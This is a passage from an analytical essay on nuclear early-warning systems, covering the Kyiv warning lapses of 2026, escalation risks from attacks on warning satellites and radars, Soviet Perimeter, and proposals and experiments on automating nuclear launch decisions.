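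The same radar corrected this error by tracking the rocket for longer, and Russian officers chose to wait for the result. Russia's warning satellites could not rule out a launch from the Norwegian Sea because they mainly watched American missile fields, but they could show that no large attack was coming from those fields. Some specialists consider the episode one of the closest calls since the Cold War, while others think the Russian system worked as intended.

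None of these five false alarms led to war, which is somewhat reassuring about the people and procedures involved. But no enemy was known to be attacking the sensors during any of them. In 1979 and 1980, officers trusted the satellite and radar crews who told them nothing was happening. They might not have if some satellites had stopped working shortly before.

### The missing warnings in Kyiv

Ukraine offers a recent, non-nuclear example of lost warning. In *'A missile reaches Kyiv in 2-4 minutes'* (Fenbert, 2026), defence ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that Ukraine depends on partners to detect Russian ballistic missile launches and that the missiles arrive in two to four minutes. During a strike on 11 July 2026, journalists in Kyiv heard the sirens two minutes after the explosions, so the alarm must have come four to six minutes after launch. Beskrestnov blamed such delays on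 ordinary system failures. False alarms also occur when satellites detect preparations at a launch site but no launch follows.

The dispute began on 13 October, when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said partners had given no warning of five missiles that hit Kyiv. More missiles arrived that evening, again without warning. President Trump, who had just publicly attacked Zelenskyy, denied that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence. In *Zelenskyy says Ukraine received no intelligence from partners about missiles*, Arhirova and Spike (2026) quoted a senior Ukrainian official who had heard the lapse described as a "failure", which suggested a cause such as the weather. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), relaying a report by the American outlet, also mentioned bad weather but added that Kyiv did not accept this excuse and feared other motives.

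On 18 October Zelenskyy told American media that the United States had "deblocked" the intelligence after three days. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that "There has been no pause" (AFP, *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). He pointed to a software problem in Ukraine's own early-warning system (Katola, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, 2026). ForUA's *США не призупиняли передачу розвідувальних даних Україні* (2026) adds that US European Command was investigating the problem and that Rubio had no information about the previous night's attack.

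A Ukrainian air force spokesman told The New Voice of Ukraine that allies gave no notice of that attack's first wave but did warn of the second, about four hours later (*Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike*, 2026). On 20 October, Zelenskyy again said that the warnings were back, this time after about a week of attacks without notice (Murdoch, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, 2026).

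The public evidence does not establish whether the United States withheld the warnings. The weather explanation is physically possible, because thick cloud can hide a missile's exhaust until the missile climbs above it, and a short-range missile burns only briefly. A software fault is also possible, and the delays in July show that warnings could fail without a political quarrel. But the October failures came within days of such a quarrel, and American officials and Zelenskyy gave incompatible accounts. No one has publicly suggested that Russia interfered with the satellites.

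The lost minutes left Ukrainians less time to take shelter. Late satellite warnings also make Ukraine use more of its scarce Patriot interceptors, the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko explained in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026). Ukraine did not have to decide within those minutes whether to launch nuclear weapons, but its government knew that warning had failed and could not tell whether anyone had caused the failure deliberately. A nuclear power with a blinded satellite would face the same problem.

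## Could an attack on satellites be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war?

A government whose warning satellites come under attack has to work out why. During the Cold War it could have assumed that a nuclear war was starting, because an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy its warning and command systems. Interceptors, lasers and malware can now threaten those systems without a nuclear explosion, and the satellites are also used in conventional wars. An enemy might attack the satellites only to win a conventional war, but the victim might conclude that nuclear missiles were coming next.

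Analysts call the underlying problem entanglement, meaning that one system has both nuclear and conventional roles, or that nuclear systems are exposed to non-nuclear attack. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued that entanglement could turn a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia into a nuclear war that neither side had planned. His main example was American warning satellites.

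### Why attack a warning satellite in a conventional war?

Warning satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles. When a satellite detects a launch, its data are used to point the radars of a missile defence system. Suppose a radar has to search a strip of sky 120 degrees wide and 10 degrees high, roughly 1,200 square degrees. If satellite data narrow the search to 25 square degrees, the radar can spend 48 times as long on each part of that area. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the extra time lets the radar detect the same missile about 2.6 times farther away, as long as the missile is above the horizon. This leaves more time to intercept the missile, and perhaps enough for a second shot.

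Russia or China would therefore gain something from blinding the satellites if American defences were stopping their conventional missiles. Late satellite warnings have recently made Ukraine use more Patriot interceptors, which suggests that the gain is real. There are also few satellites to attack. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) warned that the United States would depend on six for missile warning once it retired its older ones, which it did in September 2026. General William Shelton, then a senior American space commander, acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all possible launch areas.

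Having a motive does not mean that either country plans to act on it. Acton reports that Chinese strategists advocate attacking warning satellites in a conventional conflict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Space Strategy* (2019) disputes the common American belief that anti-satellite attacks are central to Chinese strategy. It draws on a classified Chinese military textbook from 2003, which suggests that China was copying American uses of space rather than looking for a cheap way to cripple a stronger opponent. The textbook is useful evidence of Chinese thinking in 2003, but China has built many of its counterspace weapons since then.

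FPRI finds that Russian planners have long treated the destruction of American satellites as part of a broader plan for nuclear war. American officials who believe this have reason to read a Russian attack on satellites as a nuclear move, even when Russia means it as a conventional one. An attack on ground radars could be misread in the same way. Radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska support missile defence as well as nuclear warning, and Russian experts judged in a Carnegie Endowment volume on entanglement that Russia could feasibly strike some of them with conventional weapons. Losing both satellites and radars would leave the United States without either kind of sensor it uses to confirm an attack.

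### Three routes to escalation

Acton describes the possible consequences in a shorter brief, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018). In one example, Russia fires conventional missiles at Europe, American defences intercept them, and Russia attacks the warning satellites to get more missiles through. Officials in Washington notice that the same attack would help a small nuclear strike get past the interceptors protecting the United States, and conclude that Russia is preparing one. As Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war." The brief's term for this mistake is "misinterpreted warning".

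Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how often Russia would attack the satellites for conventional reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials in the middle of a conventional war see a 2 per cent chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike, and expect it to attack the satellites in 90 per cent of such cases. An attack on the satellites would raise that 2 per cent to about 65 per cent if they think a Russia with purely conventional aims would attack them 1 per cent of the time, but only to about 6 per cent if they think it would do so 30 per cent of the time. The example shows why knowing about the conventional motive could encourage restraint, as Acton argues, although even a 6 per cent chance of an imminent nuclear strike would alarm any president.

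The second route, which Acton calls the "damage-limitation window", can lead to escalation even if Washington understands why its satellites are under attack. American strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. The strategy relies on reconnaissance satellites to find mobile missiles, and on warning satellites to guide missile defences towards any that are launched. If China began destroying these satellites in a conventional war, or seemed about to, American leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear, which would give them a reason to act early.

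Some readers could take this to mean that the United States can disarm China or Russia, so Acton added a preface rejecting that reading. Acton expects both countries to remain able to retaliate for the foreseeable future, and damage limitation would almost certainly fail. Leaders might still be reluctant to give it up as an option in a large war, partly because they might not understand how poorly it would work. Li's calculation of how many warheads it takes to hit a mobile launcher supports the view that it would work poorly.

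A review of American nuclear strategy will put less emphasis on damage limitation, according to an NBC News report cited in Liang (2026), *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) favors such a change, arguing that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. However, Colby said the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so Russia and China may not know whether the change is real.

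The same review would add options for limited nuclear strikes. Acton thinks that if a misinterpreted warning or a closing window led the United States to use nuclear weapons, it would more likely fire a few to frighten its opponent into backing down than attempt a disarming strike. New tactical weapons could make that response easier to choose, which is one reason the Arms Control Association opposes them. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, argues that they would make an adversary more hesitant to use its own. Both effects are possible, but only the first concerns how Washington would react to losing its satellites.

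Acton considers the third route, crisis instability, the most likely when the United States is the attacker. Russian warning radars can also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. Chinese air-defence radars protect both nuclear and conventional forces. American commanders might strike either kind of radar for conventional reasons, but Russia or China could interpret the strike as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Fearing the loss of its nuclear weapons, that country might then threaten to use them, or use them. It might also move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, which Washington could mistake for preparation to fire.

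Russian military thinking makes this route more plausible. A paper by Russian specialists for the Carnegie Moscow Center describes planners who expect a Western air and missile campaign like the one against Yugoslavia in 1999, lasting days or weeks and aimed at Russia's most important sites. Sergei Sukhanov, a leading designer of Russian strategic defences, argued that Russia could not build enough defences to stop such a campaign and should rely on a limited operation of "nuclear deterrence" to halt it. The paper interprets this as including limited nuclear use and says that Russian specialists widely accept the logic. It finds no sign that the United States has the means or plans for such a campaign, but a Russian commander watching missiles hit warning radars might conclude otherwise.

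Acton considers threats more likely than nuclear use, and does not claim that any of the routes leads inevitably to use. The United States could also respond to attacks on its satellites by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. The country attacked might see these conventional strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, so a misreading by the United States could lead to another by Russia or China.

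### Why spying can look like sabotage

In a crisis, a government might break into a rival's warning network for a defensive reason, such as finding out whether the rival thinks it is under attack. However, the access needed to read the data could also let an intruder alter or delete them. A defender who finds unfamiliar code may need days to learn what it does, and even code that only copies files could be a foothold for something more harmful. Acton therefore warns that the victim could mistake espionage for a destructive attack.

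In 2022, an intruder in Viasat's network sent commands that disabled customers' modems. Before then, an investigator would have had trouble telling the break-in from spying. If computers in a warning network were infected, cleaning them could mean disconnecting them during a crisis, and leaving them on would mean trusting data that an enemy might be able to change.

The difficulty of identifying an attacker makes the problem worse. In the SIPRI paper *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, Raju and Wan (2024) note that space organisations are reluctant to disclose cyberattacks and that governments have no agreed method of assessing who was responsible. A victim under pressure might blame its main enemy for an intrusion by someone else. There is no public case of a government mistaking espionage in a nuclear warning network for preparation to attack, so the concern is based on this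 reasoning rather than on past events.

### What the three governments have threatened to do

Each government has described when it might use nuclear weapons, but only some of the descriptions clearly cover warning satellites.

| Policy | Could an attack on warning systems bring a nuclear response? |
|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Yes; the policy names warning systems |
| United States, 2022 | Possibly; it covers a "narrow range" of non-nuclear strategic attacks but does not list them |
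| United States, 2026 | Possibly; officials say the declared policy has not changed |
| Russia, 2020 | Yes, if the attack would undermine Russia's nuclear response |
| Russia, November 2024 | Yes, on the same condition |
| China | No; China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first |

The first Trump administration made the most explicit American threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, saying it might use nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on warning systems. Acton knew of no earlier administration that had said this openly, and considered the threat disproportionate. Destroying a satellite would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions. Russia or China might therefore assume the president was bluffing and attack anyway. The president would then have to either back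 down, which would cast doubt on other American nuclear threats, or carry out a threat that made little sense.

That is a strong objection to the threat as a deterrent. But an administration that omits the threat may still respond with nuclear weapons, and the Biden administration left that possibility open in 2022. Colby told the Senate in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned no new formal posture review because the policy declared in Trump's first term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). Colby and Correll confirmed in August that the declared policy would not change. Russia and China would be wise to assume that the 2018 threat stands, although Colby was praising the policy as a whole, not specifically its sentence about warning systems.

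Russia's 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence allowed it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on government or military sites if disrupting those sites would undermine the response of its nuclear forces. Baklitskiy (2023), in *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, reads this as definitely covering warning satellites. Whether a particular attack meets the condition is still a matter of judgement, because the loss of one satellite or radar might not undermine the response.

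President Putin approved a revised version on 19 November 2024. It keeps that condition but loosens others. Russia previously reserved nuclear use against a conventional attack for cases that threatened the state's existence, but now requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia also now treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which fits its view of Ukraine and the United States.

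The revision also gives Russia more reason to worry about false data. The 2020 version included reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. The new one adds reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross Russia's border. Two of the conditions now depend on sensor data about an attack in progress, and leaders would have to decide whether that data was reliable while someone might be interfering with the sensors.

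China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Raju and Wan acknowledge that, taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to the loss of a satellite. But they note that Chinese military writers discuss "proactive defence" in space and cyberspace, which can include striking before an expected attack. The Center for Global Security Research (2025) also warns that China's broad idea of deterrence could lead to risky situations in space. Both points suggest that China might attack satellites early in a crisis and that the United States would then have to interpret the attack, though neither shows that China would break its nuclear pledge.

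### Do the stakes protect the satellites?

The main objection to Acton's argument is that governments already know how dangerous such attacks would be. If everyone expects an attack on warning satellites to look like the start of a nuclear war, no government has much reason to attack them for a conventional advantage. No country has ever destroyed another's satellite, which is consistent with this objection. Baklitskiy argues that nuclear deterrence helped to protect American and Soviet satellites throughout the Cold War, when attacking them offered limited gains and very large risks.

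Other protections also helped, but some no longer exist. From 1972, arms control treaties banned the two countries from interfering with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In September the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, which a Space Force spokesperson said were suitable for both attack and defence, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To*.

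Raju and Wan accept that the stakes discourage deliberate attacks on warning satellites, but doubt that the red lines are clear enough to rely on. Governments keep them vague on purpose, and each values different satellites. An attacker may think jamming or dazzling a satellite for an hour is acceptable because the effect is temporary and nobody dies, while the victim thinks only about the missiles it might fail to detect. An ordinary breakdown can also look like sabotage, even when the rival has respected every red line.

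On balance, the objection is strong against an unprovoked attack that destroys a warning satellite in peacetime. It is weaker against temporary interference, accidents, and attacks by a government that is already losing a conventional war. The long record of restraint is weak evidence about the last case, because the United States has not fought a large conventional war against Russia or China since warning satellites came into use. The belief that an attack on satellites would precede a nuclear strike helped protect them in the Cold War, but it could also make matters worse if deterrence failed, because leaders who held it would be more likely to interpret an attack that way.

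### Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars

The closest real case involved ground-based radars. On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked the early-warning site at Armavir, near Russia's Black Sea coast, and damaged at least one of its two radars. A few days later Ukraine attacked another early-warning site at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

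Ukrainian officials said the radars were watching their forces. That may have been partly true of Armavir, which could probably detect American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles over Crimea and a narrow strip of southern Ukraine. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, judged that even attacking Armavir brought little military benefit, because the missiles were already getting through. Orsk was too far away and faced the wrong direction. American officials told Ukraine they were concerned, and one said the sites had not supported Russia's war. Armavir is therefore a weak example of entanglement, and Orsk is an even weaker one.

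Russia's visible reaction was mild. Dmitry Rogozin, by then a senator, acknowledged the attacks and speculated that the United States might have known about or directed them. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response", but Acton had seen no sign of one by 6 June. Russia was holding exercises with tactical nuclear weapons at the time, but RFE/RL reported that they began shortly before the Armavir attack. Six months later Russia loosened its nuclear principles, but nothing in the revision ties the change to the radars.

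Acton nevertheless thought the attacks had raised the risk of nuclear use. Russia had other radars, so it probably lost little warning capability, but it could not know whether Ukraine would attack more of them or whether Washington was choosing the targets. Acton considered nuclear use unlikely and disproportionate. He was more concerned that Russia might raise the alert level of its nuclear forces to deter further attacks, or become more willing to launch on a false warning.

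Two other cases also ended without nuclear use. Raju and Wan note that Russia responded conventionally to Ukrainian strikes on bases that housed some of its strategic forces. On 1 June 2025, after Russia had revised its principles, Ukraine sent drones against several airfields and damaged strategic bombers. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Pavel Podvig argued that this did not meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. Ukraine seemed to have chosen bombers that took part in attacks on its territory. Podvig also thought that, after the radar strikes, the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets.

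These cases are evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear-related forces quickly leads to nuclear war. If each had carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, all three would have ended without it only about 13 per cent of the time. They are much weaker evidence against smaller risks. If the chance had been 10 per cent in each case, all three would still have ended without nuclear use about 73 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear use would be an extraordinary risk to take to damage a radar.

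The radar strikes are also an easier case than the ones that worry Acton. Russia kept most of its warning system and could see that drones had caused the damage. Above all, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. If the United States had damaged the same radars during a war with Russia, Russian leaders would have had to consider within minutes whether a nuclear strike would follow.

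## Would a state that doubts its warning automate the decision to launch?

The most drastic response to doubts about warning is to automate launch, so that a machine, once someone has switched it on, can order a nuclear strike without a further human decision. A state has five milder options and can combine them.

| Response | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ride out the attack, then retaliate | Nobody has to decide within minutes | It fails if the attack destroys the weapons or cuts off the leaders |
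| Add sensors | More time and a second check | It takes years |
| Raise the alert | Bombers, crews and leaders are ready sooner | A rival may see preparations for a first strike |
| Pre-delegate authority | Someone can still give the order if the leaders are dead | More people could start a nuclear war |
| Automate assessment | Computers sort the sensor data faster | Crews may trust a wrong answer |
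| Automate launch | The order does not wait for a person | Nobody checks the machine's conclusion |

Riding out an attack gives the best protection against false alarms, because leaders would respond to explosions rather than warnings. It requires forces that can survive and a way to reach them. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) describes communication as the weaker part. Blair, a former launch officer, was also a support officer for Looking Glass, the airborne command posts that Strategic Air Command kept flying around the clock during the Cold War. The planes' three-mile trailing antennas tended to jam as they unspooled, and studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would leave the pilots unable to steer. Engineers have since fixed some of these faults, but Blair still expected the command network to collapse within hours of a first strike, while the submarines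 could last for months.

In a 1987 study, Ashton Carter was less pessimistic than Blair and expected only a delay. An attacker relying on Blair's version would have to be confident that no order would get through, a much higher standard than expecting chaos.

Raising the alert is quick, but it has its own dangers. In October 1973 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to fight Israel, and they put nuclear forces on higher alert while President Nixon slept. Blair, on duty in an underground launch centre in Montana, took the launch keys and codes out of the safe and waited for an order to fire. Soviet forces were going on alert too. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that a high alert in Russia would probably switch the command system from routine duty to combat mode and bring the supreme commander to a command centre. Those steps make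 the system harder to disable, but a country would also take them before striking first.

A state would go beyond these options to automated launch only if its leaders accepted four premises:

1. Waiting could cost them the ability to retaliate.
2. The milder responses would not solve the problem.
3. A machine would succeed where people would be too slow, or dead.
4. The benefit is worth a higher risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

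### American generals with authority to launch

American leaders accepted the first premise in the 1950s, but they delegated the launch decision to people instead of machines. Blair writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, although Kennedy did so only by leaving Eisenhower's instructions in force. Those commanders passed that authority to other generals and admirals, including the officer in charge aboard Looking Glass.

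The authority applied only if communications had failed or the top leaders were incapacitated, and only after confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy on American or allied territory or forces. Once those conditions were met, a commander could decide almost freely how to respond. An officer who later became deputy head of Strategic Air Command told Blair that the authority would have covered an all-out attack.

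Blinding a warning satellite would not have met these conditions, because they required actual nuclear strikes. Cutting communications would have met one of them. If an enemy had fired a single warhead at an allied base while jamming links to Washington, a general could have started an all-out war that a living president was trying to avoid. Missile crews also could not have told an order the president had approved from one sent by a rogue officer, because the military held all the necessary codes.

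President Clinton and Defense Secretary William Perry quietly withdrew the authority around 1993, but left the codes spread through the military. Blair expected the question to come up again if a president chose to ride out an attack. The American record is evidence against the second premise, because for more than thirty years the United States feared decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off its leaders, and considered delegation an adequate answer. But delegation carried its own risk of accidents.

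### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union had a tradition of tighter central control. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, writes that early Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads, which a separate branch of the defence ministry kept in storage. Leaders so careful about who held the warheads had reason to dislike the American solution.

The Soviet Union also came to fear decapitation, a strike meant to kill its leaders. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, singled out the American Pershing II missiles in Europe. He said they could not reach most Soviet missiles and so could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

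The Soviet response was a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, used interviews and press accounts to reconstruct how it reportedly worked:

1. In a crisis, someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
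4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

In this version, people still made the final decision, but they were junior officers who would have known little beyond the system's reports of an explosion and of silence from Moscow. They would have had few ways to find out more.

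Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether the officers were needed. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that the system was in place and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that it was off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed the automatic trigger and that senior officials had approved it. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that it "was never realized".

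Both records are summaries written from notes, so some of the contradiction may come from the interviewers. The accounts are compatible if Akhromeev rejected a fully automatic trigger and the Soviet Union deployed the version with officers in a bunker. Horowitz and colleagues found several sources who confirmed that the system was active but were ambiguous about how automatic it was. If Surikov was right, the Soviet Union had a finished design for automated launch and turned it down, despite having perhaps the strongest motive in history to use one.

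The Soviet military also kept Perimeter secret, even from its own country's arms negotiators, according to a post by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Former officers explained that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones, which would explain the secrecy. If leaders knew that retaliation would follow their deaths, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. The best argument for such a system is that it might make a mistaken launch less likely in this way. It works only if the leaders do wait and if the system is harder to fool than the warning they are ignoring.

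Blinding early-warning satellites would not have misled Perimeter, since its sensors responded to explosions, not launches. Cutting its communications might have misled it, because jamming, a cyberattack or a coup can silence a headquarters that is still intact. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* describes how generals supporting the coup of August 1991 cut every link to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea, including those of the officers guarding the nuclear briefcase. Even if Perimeter had been switched on, the coup should not have triggered it, because nothing had exploded and the system reportedly checked its link to the General Staff, not to the president.

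A limited nuclear war would have been more dangerous. If one warhead had landed on Soviet territory while jamming cut off the General Staff, the system would have treated leaders who were alive, and perhaps negotiating, as dead. Only the officers in the bunker could then have prevented a launch.

### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force personnel, proposed that the United States build an automated system of its own. In an article available on Air University's website, they argued that new weapons are taking away the president's time to decide. They quoted an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and added that stealthy cruise missiles might give no useful warning.

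Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place fast missiles close to Russia and China, so that those countries would face the same danger and agree to negotiate. They found serious drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch. The system would be more automatic than Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles instead of waiting for an explosion. They conceded that AI is "no panacea", and that a machine cannot learn to fight a nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with the board game Go.

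In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) added that, soon after an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

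They are right that presidents are badly prepared. By their account, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with missiles in the air. Manual mode already lets a president choose a response calmly with advisers, which should be better than choosing one in six minutes. A president can decide in advance what to do if Russia fires 200 missiles, but not whether a particular report of 200 missiles is true. Automatic mode leaves that judgment to the machine, and interference makes it harder.

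Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several differently designed algorithms check the data, and to have people step in if the algorithms disagree. As with satellites and radars, this works well only if the errors are unrelated. Three algorithms that each mistake harmless data for an attack once in 1,000 cases would all do so together once in a billion cases if their errors were independent, but about once in 100,000 if 1 per cent of their errors had a common cause. All the algorithms would read data from the same satellites and radars, so an enemy who corrupted those data would create such a common cause. If corrupted data made the algorithms disagree, the decision would go back to people, who would have even less time than before.

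Their objection to riding out an attack, that it means accepting the deaths of many Americans, is also weaker than it looks. An automatic launch would not save those people, because the warheads would already be on their way. It could save them only by deterring the attack, and forces that can survive a first strike do that too.

Schwartz and Horowitz (*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026) prefer that solution, and argue that malfunctions, hacking and excessive trust in computers make automated launch too dangerous for any NATO country. They point to the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes before the stock market recovered.

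### Attacks from orbit with under ten minutes' warning

The American proposal depends on attacks that arrive too quickly for a president to respond. A fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes one orbit, might make such an attack possible. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. China tested a similar system in 2021. Wright and Fetter (2026) calculated how much warning the United States would get in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*.

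| | Ordinary intercontinental missile | Orbital weapon, launched openly | Orbital weapon, disguised as a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 to 70 minutes, or many hours |
| Warning before impact | 29 minutes | 19 minutes | 4 to 9 minutes |
| Radar confirmation | Minute 10 | Minute 15 | Perhaps only as the weapon comes down |

An openly launched orbital weapon would cut the president's time to decide or escape from about 20 minutes to ten, but Wright and Fetter think the United States could still respond. The late radar confirmation matters more, because American doctrine allows launch on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. An automated system following this rule would have to wait for the radars, as a president would. Under the same rule, blinding the satellites would rule out launch on warning, however much time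 remained. The United States would then have to ride out the attack or break its own rule, even if the decision were automated.

If a weapon were disguised as a satellite, the first warning would come when it fired its engine to leave orbit. An attack using one rocket would give eight or nine minutes of warning, and an attack using two rockets launched hours apart could give about four. Ten warheads might be enough to hit five command sites twice each. The president would probably have no time to leave, and might not hear of the attack before the warheads landed.

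Wright and Fetter consider such an attack possible but extremely risky. Countries usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, which makes surprise difficult, although an attacker could announce one early in a crisis and keep postponing it. Re-entry would heat the warheads differently than ordinary missile tests had, and a realistic test would reveal the weapon. Most of the American arsenal would still be intact, and the attacker could not know whether a successor to the president was already safe. Only a government that believed a nuclear strike against it was imminent would be likely to try.

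An automatic system that responded to warning would be poorly suited to this threat. It would have to treat an engine burn by an apparent satellite as a nuclear attack, and satellites often fire their engines. China and Russia launched 110 space rockets in 2025. At that rate, a system that mistook one in 1,000 missions for an attack would start a nuclear war about every nine years on average. A system like Perimeter would cope better, because it would wait until it had detected explosions and lost contact with the leaders. But a successor with authority to launch, waiting in a secure place, would serve the same purpose and could also communicate with others by telephone.

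### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A state might also automate its launch decisions to intimidate others. Strategists compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other driver to swerve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain that tested whether automation has that effect.

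Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that President Putin had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. People kept control of the launch in one form of the threat, while in the other AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both forms said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Members of the public read one form, and members of parliament read both in random order. The second and third experiments left out a sentence stressing that a computer would have the final say, which made an effect harder to find.

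| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| People were less willing to defy the threat | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
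| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

Oddly, the politicians became more willing to back down although they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to a machine. The effect is small, at nine points, or about ten of the 117 members.

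These experiments measure how the target of a threat reacts, not whether a government would hand over control to get that reaction. Participants learned that the system was real and switched on, whereas a real government would have to prove this without revealing the software. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their 2026 article, a state could also bluff and get the benefit without the risk. The results are therefore better evidence that a state might claim to have automated its weapons than that it would automate them.

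The motive also has little to do with doubts about warning, because a state losing a conventional war might make such a threat even if its satellites worked perfectly. But the system in the experiments would rely on warning sensors to detect NATO's aircraft, so anyone who interfered with those sensors could set it off or disable it.

### What Russia did without warning satellites

Russia is a test case because its last Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working around 2014 and early 2015, leaving it for years without continuous coverage from space. If doubts about warning quickly pushed states to automate, Russia was likely to do so. It had built Perimeter, it apparently plans to launch before enemy warheads land, and its relations with the West had collapsed after it seized Crimea.

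As far as the public record shows, Russia chose the milder responses. It relied on its ground radars and launched the first of its new satellites in November 2015. No public evidence shows that it gave commanders new authority to launch or automated the decision.

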